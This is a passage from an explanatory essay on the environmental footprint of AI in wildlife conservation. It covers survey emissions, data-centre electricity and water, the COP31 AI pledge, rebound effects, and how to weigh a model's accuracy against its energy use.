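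In an earlier trial over the same area, people rather than AI found animals that observers on the plane had missed. In 2017 a plane flew over Tsavo carrying both observers and automatic cameras, and a team then searched the photographs by eye. Lamprey, Pope and colleagues (2019) compared the two counts in *Comparing An Automated High-definition Oblique Camera System To Rear-seat-observers*. They also had people re-examine a random sample of 11,553 images to estimate how many animals the first reading had missed. After correcting for those misses, they found that the observers on the plane had missed 14% of elephants, 48% of zebras, 60% of giraffes and 66% of large antelopes. Observers in a separate count of the whole area, about a month earlier, had missed 27% of elephants.

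According to Africa Geographic's *Counting animals*, observers miss animals because they have at most seven seconds to count each area. A reviewer can enlarge a photograph and study it for as long as necessary, so the gain in accuracy came from the cameras. The evidence is weaker for elephants than for giraffes, because the corrected estimate was 16,681 elephants, give or take 4,047, a range that just includes the separate count of 12,722.

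Save the Elephants' *New Tech to Count Elephants* reports that 12 people took nine months to review about 180,000 images from the 2017 trial. This account is so similar to that of the 2025 survey that the two may partly describe the same work. But the numbers of images, reviewers and missed animals all differ, and the charity did send two planes to the February 2025 census.

Cameras make a survey more accurate, but they also create a backlog of images that only a large team or a program can clear. Development Seed, a mapping company, says analysis time increases "from days to months" and that typically fewer than 2% of the images contain anything of interest. An AI system that could reliably discard the rest would be very useful even if it never identified a species.

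The charity does not appear to have published its models' accuracy or energy use, so their reliability is unclear. Save the Elephants' *Annual Report 2025* (2026) says that cameras and AI are transforming the monitoring of wildlife populations, but gives no error rate with that claim. The models' accuracy would not be hard to test, because their results could be compared with those from the reviewers' nine months of work. Delplanque et al. (2024) have already applied deep learning to photographs from the same kind of survey. Human counts also have large errors. Allin (2025) tested helicopter crews over 23 camps belonging to two game breeders and reported an average accuracy of 73.8%, with a range from 23.3% to 100%.

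If a gaming computer draws 500 watts and "hours" means a full day, the analysis uses 12 kWh and emits 1.6 kg even at the British factor. Nine reviewers with 30-watt laptops would use about 420 kWh in nine months. Taking the photographs emits far more than the analysis or the review. In 2017 the plane flew 3,004 kilometres to collect 67,000 of the images. The Sheldrick planes averaged about 137 kilometres an hour in the 2025 census, and at that speed the flight would take 22 hours and emit roughly 2.5 tonnes. These estimates leave out the energy that Save the Elephants used to train its models. Training would have to use about 19,000 kWh to match the flight's emissions.

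### Where computing is not small

Computing accounts for a larger share of emissions when nobody has to travel. *AI-based satellite survey offers independent assessment of migratory wildebeest numbers* (2025), a study of the Serengeti herds, is an example. It covers more than 4,000 square kilometres in each of two years, and there were too many images for people to count the animals by hand, according to the University of Oxford's *AI enhances wildebeest survey*. People still labelled 70,417 wildebeest to train the two models.

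The models found fewer than 600,000 wildebeest, about half the accepted number. They detected 83.8% of the wildebeest in the test images, and 83.2% of their detections were correct. Missed animals and false detections nearly cancel out in the total, so if the test images were typical, the models' errors can't explain the gap. Either many animals were missing from the satellite images, perhaps because they were under trees or outside the area, or the accepted number is too high. No crew flew over the herds, so computing probably produced a large share of the project's emissions, if we leave out the satellites.

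The amount was probably still small. At the finest resolution of such satellites, an image of roughly 1,000 by 1,000 pixels covers a square of land 300 metres across. If each image took 160 joules, the earlier estimate for MegaDetector with a large classifier, one pass over 4,000 square kilometres would use about 2 kWh. One pass over Africa's 30 million square kilometres would use nearly 15,000 kWh. Monthly passes would use 178,000 kWh a year and emit 71 tonnes of CO2, at 0.4 kg per kWh. A project on that scale has good reason to compare models by energy use.

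Drones also cut travel emissions while producing more images. SAnews' *Kruger National Park embarks on ecological aerial survey using UAVs and AI* (2026) describes a plan to photograph a million hectares of the South African park and count more than 50 species. The survey should produce 50 to 60 million images and up to 200 terabytes of data. *Kruger National Park uses drones and AI to map 1 million hectares* (Williams, 2026) reports that by late November the drones had flown more than 800 missions and over 60,000 kilometres, covering nearly 600,000 hectares.

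Analysing 55 million images once, at 160 joules each, would take about 2,400 kWh. If the drones run on batteries and use 20 watt-hours per kilometre, flying the whole area would take about 2,000 kWh, so the computing would use more energy than the flights. For storage, ten 20-terabyte disks drawing 5 watts each would use another 440 kWh a year if they were always on, and would exceed the analysis in less than six years. The park also wants a detailed digital model of the landscape, which will need an unknown amount of further computing.

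Yet the survey may emit much less than the method it replaces. South Africa burns a lot of coal, so its electricity emits 0.9 kg per kWh, and at that rate the flying and analysis together emit about 4 tonnes. A crew working at the pace of Geldard's would emit about 19 tonnes over the same area and collect far less detail. Computing can make up most of a project's footprint simply because the project has eliminated the larger sources of emissions.

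Video produces images even faster. One camera filming at 30 frames a second produces 2.6 million frames a day. At 160 joules per frame, analysing them all would use 115 kWh a day, about fourteen times what BirdNET uses for a recorder in a year. A graphics card would probably need less, but the total would still be large. The Nature Conservancy, an American charity, uses AI to count the fish that commercial boats catch. Volcovici reports that its cameras analyse the video on board, partly to save the energy of sending it to a data centre. The boats would go to sea anyway, so the monitoring project's footprint excludes their diesel and may come mostly from the cameras and computing.

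Training a large model repeatedly is the clearest exception. One set of 200 runs to choose Perch's settings used 5 to 7 MWh, enough to run BirdNET for 600 to 900 recorder-years. Meta's whole DINOv3 project emitted about 2,600 tonnes of CO2 equivalent, as much as the flights for 15 national censuses by the estimate above.

By contrast, a survey the size of Gothenburg's might need no car if the team cycled between its 30 sites. By the earlier estimates for its batteries and computing, computing would then produce between a tenth and a third of the survey's emissions, but the total would be less than the emissions from driving 100 kilometres.

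### Savings that cost nothing

Suppose a project emits 2,000 kg through travel and 8 kg through computing, and a software change would halve the computing emissions. The change would save 4 kg, as much as driving 24 kilometres less, however much the project emits through travel. Whether to make the change depends on that saving and on how much work and money it would take.

Some ways to reduce computing take almost no effort. If the animals stay in view for several seconds, a program can check one video frame a second instead of 30, which cuts the energy used for analysis from 115 kWh a day to less than 4. A team that saves its detections doesn't have to run the model again for the next question. The World Resources Institute similarly stores chatbot answers so that identical queries need no further processing, according to Volcovici.

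Replacing the network to save energy can lower accuracy. Switching from BirdNET to WrenNet on a Pi saves at most 7.6 kWh per recorder-year, or 1 kg of CO2 equivalent. If WrenNet's mistakes caused one extra 7-kilometre drive to check a record, that would cancel the saving, even without counting the time spent listening to false detections.

Staff time is also limited, so a manager with one afternoon to spend on emissions would usually do better to combine two site visits than to compare classifiers. Software developers have more reason to work on efficiency, because their improvements reach every user. If BirdNET's developers saved 1 joule per clip without losing accuracy, their users would save 278 kWh for every billion clips just by installing the update.

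## Data centres and conservation's share of responsibility

A conservation group that runs BirdNET on its own laptop can work out how much electricity it uses. Many groups also use chatbots and other online services, which run in data centres, buildings full of servers. Data centres together use about as much electricity as France. Environmental groups are among those campaigning against new ones, and Volcovici reports that they now have to justify their own use of AI as a result.

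### How much electricity, and how much of it for AI

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, estimates that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that they will use 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of the world's electricity. Electricity use by AI-focused data centres grew by 50% in 2025, compared with 17% for all data centres.

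Most of this electricity still goes to uses other than AI, such as video streaming, online shopping and cloud storage. In *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use*, a United Nations University report, Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues (2026) attribute about 20% of it to AI in 2025 and expect this share to reach 40% in 2030. The table gives their figures, along with AI's electricity use in 2025, calculated from the 20% share.

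| | 2025 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity, all data centres (TWh) | 448 | 945 |
| Electricity, AI only (TWh) | about 90 | 378 |
| Emissions, all data centres (million tonnes of CO2 equivalent) | 189 | 399 |
| Water, all data centres (trillion litres) | 4.5 | 9.3 |
| Land, all data centres (square kilometres) | 6,900 | 14,500 |

The last three rows cover all data centres, though they are easily mistaken for AI's own footprint. UNRIC's *UN Scientists* (2026), the press release for the report, opens by saying that "AI's water use" in 2030 will match the needs of 1.3 billion people, but that figure is for every data centre, and AI would account for about 40% of it.

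The 2030 figures also seem to be based on electricity getting no cleaner, because emissions are 0.42 kg per kWh in both years. The IEA expects data centres to emit around 350 million tonnes in 2035, or about 2% of the emissions from the world's electricity.

Conservation's share of AI's electricity use must be tiny. If a million conservation workers each sent a chatbot 20 prompts every working day, they would use 1.2 million kWh a year, based on the earlier estimate of 1.2 kWh per person. That is about one part in 75,000 of the electricity AI used in 2025.

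### Low carbon, but not low water or land

Dividing Aczel and colleagues' totals for water and land by the electricity gives about 10 litres of water and 150 square centimetres of land per kWh. These world averages cover generating the electricity but not the data centres' own buildings. A year of BirdNET's calculations for one recorder uses 8.1 kWh, which would take about 80 litres of water and an eighth of a square metre of land.

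The carbon, water and land footprints often move in different directions. Replacing coal with bioenergy, which means burning crops or wood, cuts emissions by 72% on average, but uses more than 30 times the water and 100 times the land because the fuel has to be grown. Brazil gets most of its electricity from hydropower. Its emissions per kWh are 77% below the world average, but its water and land footprints are nearly triple the average because reservoirs flood land and lose water to evaporation.

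Aczel concludes in the press release that renewables solve one problem while creating others. That is true of bioenergy and large dams, but a wind turbine needs hardly any water, and a solar panel on a roof takes up no extra land. Water estimates also vary widely with the method. Volcovici cites an IEA projection of 1.2 trillion litres for data centres in 2030, about an eighth of the United Nations University's figure, probably mostly because the methods treat reservoirs and energy crops differently.

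### From a data centre to a species

Mines for lithium, cobalt and rare earths clear habitat, use up water and pollute rivers. Power stations and reservoirs take land. Cooling and electricity generation take water from rivers and groundwater that fish and amphibians also need, and emissions warm the climate faster than some species can move or adapt. Discarded equipment can release toxic substances, and Aczel and colleagues expect AI to produce up to 2.5 million tonnes of electronic waste a year by 2030. In *Toxic AI boom breathes new life into a dying forever chemical industry*, written for Greenpeace USA, Smith (2026) also warns of PFAS, synthetic chemicals that would stay in water and soil for generations.

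The harm from using a litre of water depends on where it comes from. Microsoft's data centre at Middenmeer in the Netherlands used about 84 million litres in 2021, a drought year, compared with earlier estimates of 12 to 20 million. Around Querétaro in Mexico, data centres are expanding while a long drought shrinks the reservoirs. The press release also mentions Uruguay, where a drought in 2023 made Montevideo's tap water unsafe, but the data centre there was only a plan at the time and can't have contributed.

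Few researchers have tried to measure the harm to species. Luna Carmeno and colleagues reviewed 523 environmental studies of AI and found that 72% dealt with energy or carbon dioxide and fewer than 5% with water, while biodiversity and land use rarely came up. Their main searches ended in 2024. In 2025 Shi, Kumar, Hua and Ding proposed two measures of damage to biodiversity in *When Servers Meet Species*, one for making, transporting and discarding hardware and the other for generating the electricity it uses.

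ReCiPe 2016, a widely used life-cycle assessment method, can provide a rough version of the electricity measure. It expresses damage in species-years, and one species-year is roughly one species missing for one year. Each kilogram of CO2 equivalent counts as 2.8 billionths of a species-year, each cubic metre of water as 13.5 billionths, and each square metre of cropland occupied for a year as 8.9 billionths. The next table applies these factors to 10 TWh of electricity, treating all the land as cropland.

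| Species-years per 10 TWh | From emissions | From water | From land | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World average electricity | 11.8 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 14.5 |
| Brazilian electricity | 2.7 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 10.8 |

Moving a data centre's demand from an average electricity grid to Brazil's would cut its carbon emissions by 77%, but would reduce the estimated damage to species by only about a quarter. Carbon emissions cause the largest part of that damage on an average grid, so they are a reasonable first measure there, but they leave out most of the damage on a grid that depends on dams.

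A conservation group would want to know which valley the reservoir flooded, but these averages give little information about any particular place. They also leave out mining and chemical pollution, and they count a square metre of ordinary farmland the same as a square metre of the only valley where a frog species lives.

### What fifteen organisations told Reuters

In November 2026, Volcovici reported for Reuters on interviews with 15 large environmental, conservation and development organisations. All of them used AI in some form and were concerned about the environmental effects of data centres. Many thought that AI's benefits currently outweigh its drawbacks, because it lets them do work that used to be difficult, expensive or impossible. These organisations aren't a random sample, and small groups with less money for software may answer differently.

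Ali Swanson, who leads Conservation International's work on AI, accepts that AI can harm the environment but says it helps the group act faster. In Cambodia, AI assesses hotspots that satellites detect and sends alerts about possible wildfires to community forest patrols. A late alert is much less useful than an early one, so speed is a good reason to use AI here. Swanson says the group must be thoughtful about using AI, but Volcovici mentions no specific limit.

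The Nature Conservancy limits its use of data centres by using cameras on fishing boats that analyse video on board. Vienna Saccomanno, a senior scientist there, says this took a lot of work but was worth it, partly to reduce the group's carbon footprint.

The World Resources Institute (WRI), a research group, uses AI to speed up its climate and environmental analyses. It stores answers for reuse and restricts image and video generation. Restricting images and videos is a sensible place to start. Aczel and colleagues estimate that a typical image uses 2.9 watt-hours and a long, high-resolution video more than 415. Going without one such video saves about as much electricity as 1,700 median text prompts use, based on Google's figure for a prompt.

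Greenpeace International uses some AI tools too, mainly because the software it relies on includes them. Its internal guidelines call for transparency, human oversight and "intentional" use, but it would rather avoid AI. Its campaigner Katrin Xueying Wu questions whether so many huge data centres need to exist, while other organisations ask how to use AI responsibly.

Opposition to data centres is about more than carbon. In *Draining water and straining grids*, Rebbani describes communities from India to Chile that oppose them over water, electricity costs, pollution and land. In *The energy and environmental impact of AI and how it undermines democracy*, Leman objects that the AI boom concentrates profit and power while other people bear the burden. Making models more efficient or running data centres entirely on wind power would not address that objection.

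### Adding to demand

One argument for holding conservation partly responsible for these harms is that its use of AI adds to demand for data centres. Companies build them because they expect customers, including conservation groups.

Even a single small group shares responsibility for the growth of data centres. As with retraining, each extra prompt has a small chance of being the one that makes a company add a server, so on average it is responsible for a small share of that server.

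But the same reasoning also limits conservation's share of responsibility. An organisation with 1,000 staff, each using 1.2 kWh of chatbot electricity a year, would be responsible for about 500 kg of CO2 equivalent and 12,000 litres of water at the world averages. The emissions are a quarter of those from one return flight between London and Nairobi. Emissions and water use on this scale are probably justified if the chatbot helps staff to protect a wetland, but they are still a waste if it writes newsletters that nobody reads.

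The total depends heavily on what people ask for. According to the IEA, video generation, long reasoning and agent tasks can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query. If one request in a hundred used a thousand times the energy of the others, the organisation's total would be about eleven times as high. Limits like WRI's are therefore more useful than asking staff to send fewer short questions.

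The argument hardly applies to a classifier that runs on a laptop. Save the Elephants analyses its aerial photographs with models trained on gaming graphics cards, and a ranger can run SpeciesNet at a field station. Both need electricity and chips, but processing more images this way does not add to the demand for data centres. The argument still applies to Google's training of SpeciesNet and to any retraining that its users cause.

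### Lending the industry a good name

Conservation could also help the industry by improving its reputation. A company that wants to build a data centre beside a river can point out that its AI helps protect chimpanzees. If this makes officials or neighbours more willing to accept the project, a small wildlife programme could cause far more harm than its own electricity use does.

Research on AI may already give too favourable a picture of its environmental effects. Luna Carmeno and colleagues judged that 82% of the environmental studies they reviewed presented AI's effects as positive. The figure was 92% among studies of particular applications, such as smart electricity grids, but only 53% among studies of wider effects, including changes in how much people consume. Many of the applications exist to help the environment, so it isn't surprising that they look good. Like the use of AI to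 count elephants, they are a poor guide to the effects of the industry as a whole.

The benefit to technology companies' reputations from conservation work is hard to measure, but it probably depends more on publicity than on the amount of computing involved. The Jane Goodall Institute developed its tool for reading field notes with Amazon, which can publicise the partnership. A group that downloads a free model and tells nobody gives the developer very little to advertise.

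A group that uses AI can also still criticise it. WRI, which uses AI itself, publicly criticised a pledge on sustainable AI in October 2026 for lacking accountability. That is only one case, and a charity that depended on free computing from a technology company might have kept quiet without anyone outside noticing. A group can lower this risk by declining publicity clauses and keeping the right to criticise its supplier.

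### Campaigning against data centres while using them

Whether a data centre drains an aquifer doesn't depend on whether its critics use chatbots. Accusing them of inconsistency is therefore the weakest argument about data centres, though it is the easiest to make.

A group's campaign goals also matter. In WRI's *Antalya AI Pledge Must Turn Climate Ambition into Accountability* (2026), Evan Tachovsky, the institute's chief data and AI officer, calls for clean power, full disclosure of energy and water use, companies that pay for their own grid upgrades, and a say for local communities. A group can want all of these rules and still use today's AI services, just as a person can use electricity while campaigning for cleaner power stations.

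Greenpeace is in a more awkward position because it questions whether the new data centres are necessary. If it chose to use AI heavily, it would add to the demand for them. But it reports using AI mainly where its software already includes it, and replacing ordinary office software could be expensive. Its guidelines on intentional use are a reasonable response if staff can turn the AI features off.

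To be consistent, a conservation group that wants companies to publish their energy use should publish its own, including the number of requests it makes and the models it uses. It may not be able to calculate its energy use in kilowatt-hours from these, because many providers don't publish the energy used per request. The group would then have a good reason to ask for disclosure as a condition of buying the service.

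A ranger who runs a classifier on a laptop is no more inconsistent in opposing a new data centre than anyone else who owns a computer.

### The pledge at COP31

The pledge that WRI criticised came from Turkey, which hosted the COP31 climate conference in Antalya in November 2026. The *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge* covers cleaner and more efficient infrastructure, responsible design and purchasing, reporting of environmental impacts, and support for using AI against climate change, especially in developing countries. It is voluntary and creates "no new obligations". Countries can also choose further commitments from an annex, such as asking AI providers to disclose their energy use.

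The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's technology agency, launched the pledge with the Turkish hosts on 16 November. *COP31 AI pledge draws little support from US tech giants* (2026) reports 90 endorsements at the launch, including nine countries. South Korea was the only large country to sign, and Alibaba the only big technology company. Amazon declined to comment, and Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia did not respond. Anadolu Ajansı's *Antalya Yapay Zeka Taahhüdü'ne 80 destek beyanı, 271 somut taahhüt* quotes a Turkish minister who that day counted 80 endorsements and 271 specific commitments.

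ITU (2026) promises that yearly tracking until 2030 will ensure accountability, but the pledge only invites signatories to review their collective progress, so a country or company that did nothing would face no penalty. WRI also notes that the pledge has no safeguards for water and air quality and no commitment to involve communities in data centre decisions. None of the pledge's four areas of action mentions wildlife.

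The pledge is open for signature until the next conference, at the end of 2027. For now it covers few of the companies whose services conservationists use. Civil society groups can also sign, and a conservation group that did so could apply the part on purchasing to its own contracts.

### When efficiency increases use

In the nineteenth century the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient use of coal in England had not reduced the amount burned. Coal power became cheaper, so people used more of it. Economists call this the rebound effect, and its size is:

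rebound = 1 − (actual saving ÷ expected saving)

BirdNET's computation per clip, for example, fell by 59% between versions 2.1 and 2.4. If energy use fell in proportion and people analysed the same number of clips, they would save 59% of the energy. If they analysed 1.5 times as many clips because each needed less computation, they would save only 39%, losing about a third of the expected saving to rebound. At nearly 2.5 times as many clips, the rebound would be 100% and they would save no energy.

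Aczel and colleagues warn that the same thing is happening to AI in general. The IEA's figures fit this but don't prove it. The IEA says that energy per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, yet electricity use at AI-focused data centres grew by 50% in 2025. If the kind of task had stayed the same, that growth would have required at least 15 times as many tasks. The number of users only tripled, so much of the growth probably came from heavier use and more demanding tasks. Some of it would have happened anyway because the models became more capable, and only the growth caused by lower costs counts as rebound.

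### More sensors

In wildlife monitoring, electricity costs too little for efficiency savings to cause much rebound. Running BirdNET for one recorder for a year uses about £2 of electricity at 25p per kWh. Halving that saves £1, while another recorder costs £50 or more.

Saving labour can lead people to collect more data. At the pace of the lemur study, labelling a year of continuous sound from one recorder would take a person nearly three years of full-time work, and almost nobody would record around the clock if all the labelling had to be done by hand. When a network can process most of the recordings, it becomes reasonable to put up 30 recorders, or to photograph a whole national park. Longer battery life has a similar effect, because one person can look after more devices.

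The extra equipment can easily add more carbon emissions than efficient software saves. An AudioMoth that stores all its audio runs for about 210 hours on a set of batteries, so a year of continuous recording takes 42 sets of three AA batteries. Making those batteries emits about 13 kg of CO2 equivalent. Halving BirdNET's calculations saves about half a kilogram per recorder, so one additional recorder would cancel the saving on about 25 others. The difference is smaller for most projects because they record for only part of the day.

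To find out whether this happens, researchers could compare the number of sensors and hours of recording in projects before and after they adopted a more energy-efficient model. They would need similar projects that kept the old model for comparison, because falling recorder prices and changes in grant funding also affect how much projects record. They could also ask managers why they expanded monitoring. If managers say it was because they no longer pay people to listen to as many hours of recordings, the increase came from AI saving labour rather than from its energy efficiency.

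The growth can be worthwhile. If more efficient analysis leads a park to survey a forest that nobody had surveyed before, the park uses more energy but also learns something. The extra monitoring is justified if it changes a decision, such as where to send patrols or whether to allow logging. It is a waste if the recordings sit unused on a disk, and it can do harm if the devices end up as litter or poachers use the data to find rare animals.

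The benefit of each added recorder also shrinks as a survey grows, while its cost stays about the same. In a simple survey with independent sites, the uncertainty in an average falls with the square root of the number of sites. Going from 10 sites to 40 takes 30 more recorders and halves the uncertainty. Halving it again takes another 120 recorders.

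## Whether efficiency should weigh in judging conservation AI

Gascoyne and Lomas conclude that their bat detector is sustainable because it needs little energy, time and hardware. They also call it equitable. Earlier in the paper, they describe acoustic monitoring in general as sustainable, whichever program analyses the sound. "Sustainable" has at least four meanings in this debate, and a tool can be sustainable in one sense but not in another.

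### Four meanings of "sustainable"

Efficiency most commonly means that making and running a tool takes little energy, water and material. DeepFaune-UK does well by this measure, because each of Fergus's training runs emitted less than 200 grams of CO2 equivalent. But it mistook red squirrels for greys, so relying on it to trap greys could harm nature even if it used little electricity.

People also call a tool sustainable when nature is better off with it than without it, which can be true even if its footprint isn't small. The 2017 flights over Tsavo emitted roughly 2.5 tonnes, and the photographs showed that observers had been missing more than half of the giraffes. If the park uses the better count to improve giraffe protection, the survey was probably worth its fuel, so it can't be judged by its emissions alone.

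For a manager, a sustainable tool is often one the project can afford to keep running. Trap Tracker RT, the alert program from Fergus's group, runs on an organisation's own computer, so it should keep working even if the group loses its funding. But Fergus has released it only for research and non-commercial use and offers no commercial licence, so an ecological consultancy paid to survey building sites presumably can't use it.

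Access is fair if the people who live and work near the wildlife can obtain a tool, use it and adapt it. In a letter quoted in *Technology needs to unite conservation, not divide it*, conservation researchers ask for all tools to be "open source and thoroughly documented". Fergus's earlier hosted service, Conservation AI, did well on access because it was free, but it closed, so projects could not depend on it.

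Gascoyne and Lomas have good evidence that a project could afford to keep their detector running, since it needs only an ordinary laptop. Its footprint is almost certainly small too. A test on labelled recordings can't show whether the detector benefits bats.

### The argument for lighter models

The case against deep networks is easier to assess as a series of steps. The steps are a reconstruction, but Gascoyne and Lomas defend something close to each one.

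1. Deep networks cost much more energy, time and hardware than lightweight methods.
2. The difference is large enough to matter.
3. The lightweight method does the job as well.
4. So conservationists should prefer the lightweight method.

Deep networks don't reliably need more energy, time or hardware than shallow ones, which is a problem for step 1. Some convolutional networks, such as DrongoNet-Micro, are nearly as small as a Hopfield network, and downloading a pretrained model adds almost nothing to the energy used to train it. A defender of step 1 can point to two models that a project might realistically choose between. On a Raspberry Pi, BirdNET uses 16 times as much energy per clip as WrenNet, so step 1 is true of that pair, although it is false as a general claim about deep networks.

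Many ecologists would reject step 2. TFCA Portal's *How AI is reshaping wildlife conservation for better or worse* quotes Laura Pollock, a quantitative ecologist at McGill University, who doubts that her field's computing harms the environment because "the models we're running aren't huge". The figures support her for a typical survey, since running BirdNET for one recorder for a year produces about the same emissions as a short drive. But energy does matter for battery-powered recorders and for monthly satellite surveys of a whole continent. Pollock's answer may also stop being true if the field adopts much larger models. In the same article, Tanya Berger-Wolf, a computational ecologist who has written a paper with her, calls image recognition "old-school AI" and wants the field to attempt more.

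Another defence of step 2 is that waste is wrong however small it is. This is a good reason to accept savings that have no downside, but a poor one for giving up accuracy or staff time.

Step 3 has the least evidence. Gascoyne and Lomas did not run a CNN on their test files. When other researchers compared simple methods with CNNs directly, the simple methods did well with a few species but badly with two dozen kinds of call. However, the argument would still work with a weaker version of step 3, because a light method doesn't have to equal the best network if it is accurate enough for the decision. Suppose a zoo wants to know whether its lemurs grumble more after it changes their enclosure. The detector built by Lomas and colleagues found 80% of the grumbles. That would be enough if it found about 80% both before and after the change.

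Ammar, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and decision support in applied ecology*, recommend that developers decide in advance, ideally with the people who will use the results, how accurate a model must be. Otherwise a developer can test a light model first and then declare that whatever it scored is sufficient.

Even if the first three steps hold, the conclusion follows only if nothing else favours the heavier model. People running a long-term survey have a reason to keep the program they already use. If a new detector finds 10% more calls than the old one, the population index will rise by 10% even if the number of bats hasn't changed. They can correct for this by running the new detector on their old recordings, but only if they kept them, and the work takes computing and staff time. The fourth step should therefore be that conservationists should prefer the lightweight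 method when other things are equal.

### What a false alarm costs

Other things are often not equal, because the lighter model makes more mistakes. Suppose that it raises the rate of false alarms in camera-trap pictures by one percentage point. On a million images, someone then has about 10,000 more pictures to check. At five seconds each, on a computer that draws 50 watts:

10,000 × 5 s = 50,000 s ≈ 14 hours

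14 hours × 50 W = 0.7 kWh

By the earlier estimate, MegaDetector with a large classifier uses 44 kWh for a million images. A model that needed half as much would save 22 kWh, and the project would use less energy overall until the lighter model added about 32 percentage points of false alarms. Judging models by energy alone would therefore mean accepting many more mistakes.

Counting wages reverses the result. At £15 an hour, 14 hours of checking costs about £210, while 22 kWh of electricity costs about £5.50 at 25p per kWh. Even a model that used no electricity would save only £11, enough to pay for 44 minutes of checking. A rise of a twentieth of a percentage point in the false-alarm rate would add that much checking.

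Avoiding a hardware purchase can justify a larger loss of accuracy. The Oregon group paid $2,750, or about £2,100, for its gaming computer. If a lighter model had made that purchase unnecessary, the saving would have paid for 140 hours of checking, enough to cover a rise of ten percentage points in false alarms on a million images. But the computer will last for several surveys, and if its price is spread over five million images, the saving would cover a rise of only two points.

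Differences between real models can be much larger than a percentage point. DeepFaune-UK wrongly detected an animal in 30% of empty pictures and SpeciesNet in 7%. If those rates held for a million pictures of which 96% were empty, as in Oregon, DeepFaune-UK would raise about 220,000 more false alarms than SpeciesNet. Checking them would take over 300 hours and cost £4,600. A project could run both models and keep only the pictures in which both detect an animal. This would save most of those hours, but it would use more electricity and risk losing animals that SpeciesNet misses.

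### What a missed species costs

The person checking the pictures can correct a false alarm in a few seconds, but a missed animal goes uncorrected because nobody looks at that picture again.

Suppose a rare cat appears in three of the million pictures. A model that recognises it 90% of the time has a 0.1% chance of missing all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), and one that recognises it 70% of the time has a 2.7% chance. If the cat appears in only one picture, the chances of missing it are 10% and 30%. The three-picture figures assume that each mistake is independent of the others, which is optimistic. DeepFaune-UK's main test contained three pictures of red squirrels, and the model got all of them wrong.

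Such a failure barely changes overall accuracy. The test had 20,212 pictures, so naming all three squirrels correctly would have raised the score by only about 0.015 percentage points. Two models can have the same overall accuracy even if one never recognises the legally protected species.

If a survey misses the only rare cat in a forest, the result might be a logging permit. We can put a price on the electricity and carbon that the lighter model saved. At £300 a tonne, the 2.9 kg of carbon from 22 kWh comes to 87p. We can't measure the value of the cat in the same way, so people have to judge it, and they will disagree. But few conservationists would accept any noticeable risk of losing the cat to save 87p worth of carbon.

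Combining accuracy and energy into a single score by dividing one by the other is a bad idea. If one model finds 90% of the animals with 10 kWh and another finds 45% with 1 kWh, the second scores five times as high, even though it misses more than half of the animals. Using the score means accepting a trade-off between missed animals and energy use that nobody has discussed.

Ammar and colleagues advise reporting precision and recall rather than accuracy alone, for much the same reason. They describe how the British Bat Survey, in which volunteers put out recorders across the country, handles missed bats and false alarms. The survey sets its detection program to be sensitive so that it misses few bats, and accepts the extra work of having experts filter out the false alarms.

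### Four ways to decide

The next table compares four invented models for a survey of a million camera-trap pictures, 40,000 of which contain animals. All four raise the same number of false alarms.

| Model | Animals found | Energy for the survey (kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95.0% | 44 |
| B | 94.5% | 20 |
| C | 88.0% | 3 |
| D | 86.0% | 8 |

A project that ignores efficiency picks A. One that treats accuracy differences below one point as ties, and breaks ties by efficiency, picks B. One that can use at most 5 kWh picks C, the only model it can run. The last approach is to discard any model that is less accurate and uses more energy than another. This removes D, which finds fewer animals than C and uses more energy, but leaves A, B and C.

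Ammar and colleagues favour the tie-break, recommending energy-efficient models "where comparable performance can be achieved". The difficulty is deciding what counts as comparable. If the models were tested on 400 animals, half a point is two animals, a gap that chance could easily produce, so B is the sensible choice. But if a large test has shown that the gap is real, A will find 200 more animals than B in this survey for an extra 24 kWh. That is £6 of electricity, or 3p an animal, which most managers would gladly pay. So two models should count as tied if the gap between them could easily be due to chance or wouldn't affect any decision. They should also be tied on each species that matters, since an average would hide the difference on squirrels.

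An energy budget makes sense where energy is limited. A camera with a solar panel that supplies 50 watt-hours a day has 5 kWh for a hundred days, and model A would use that up before the season ended. In an office with mains power, a 5 kWh budget would mean missing 2,800 animals to save about £10. A budget of 50 kWh would lead to the same choice of model as ignoring efficiency. If the survey needs to find at least 90% of the animals and has only 5 kWh, none of the four models is suitable, and the project has to change something else, for example by taking fewer pictures. The British Bat Survey calculates in advance how much recording it needs to detect a trend, and it keeps only selected audio, which saves energy whatever program it runs.

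The safest rule is to discard a model only when another is both more accurate and less energy-hungry, because this never gives up accuracy to save energy. However, the rule often discards few models. In the yellowhammer contest, the detectors in the earlier table that took longer were also more accurate, so the rule would have kept all four. Adding more measures means it discards even fewer. For example, MegaDetector's compact version finds more animals than its predecessor but is wrong more often when it reports one, so neither version is better on every measure. The rule suits developers, who can publish every model it keeps and let users choose one that fits their batteries and species.

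For analysis on mains power, the best of the four options seems to be using efficiency only to choose between equally accurate models. This sacrifices no accuracy and still gives developers a reason to make their models efficient. For devices that run on a battery, the energy budget has to come first.

### What conservation researchers have proposed

In *Beyond the Hype*, Sandbrook (2024) lists AI's demand for energy, land and water among its risks to conservation, along with misuse by bad actors, biased training data, and harmful changes to staffing and working practices. A classifier that needs less computation would reduce only the first of these risks. His main complaint is that the field has been too optimistic about technology, which can distract it from other kinds of action. He recommends that conservationists consider unintended consequences, be transparent about their use of AI,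 and protect the sector's staff, skills and independence.

Sandbrook also wants the field to invest in research and advocacy on how AI changes society. In the University of Cambridge's *To save nature, AI needs our help* (2025), he says that AI will probably affect biodiversity most through these changes. For example, AI could help farmers grow more food on less land, or lengthen lives in rich countries, where each person has a large environmental footprint. If he is right, an organisation that spends months finding the most efficient classifier is working on a small part of the problem.

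*The potential for AI to revolutionize conservation* (Reynolds, Beery and colleagues, 2024) reports a horizon scan, in which experts propose and rank developments that may soon become important. A panel of 27 specialists selected 21 promising uses of AI from 104 ideas and discussed possible harms. Bigger models need more computation, bandwidth, power and expertise, and the panel warned that the cost could put AI out of reach for conservationists. They thought the danger was limited because conservationists need large general models like ChatGPT less than small specialised ones. That view was reasonable in 2024 but is less secure now that so many conservation groups use chatbots.

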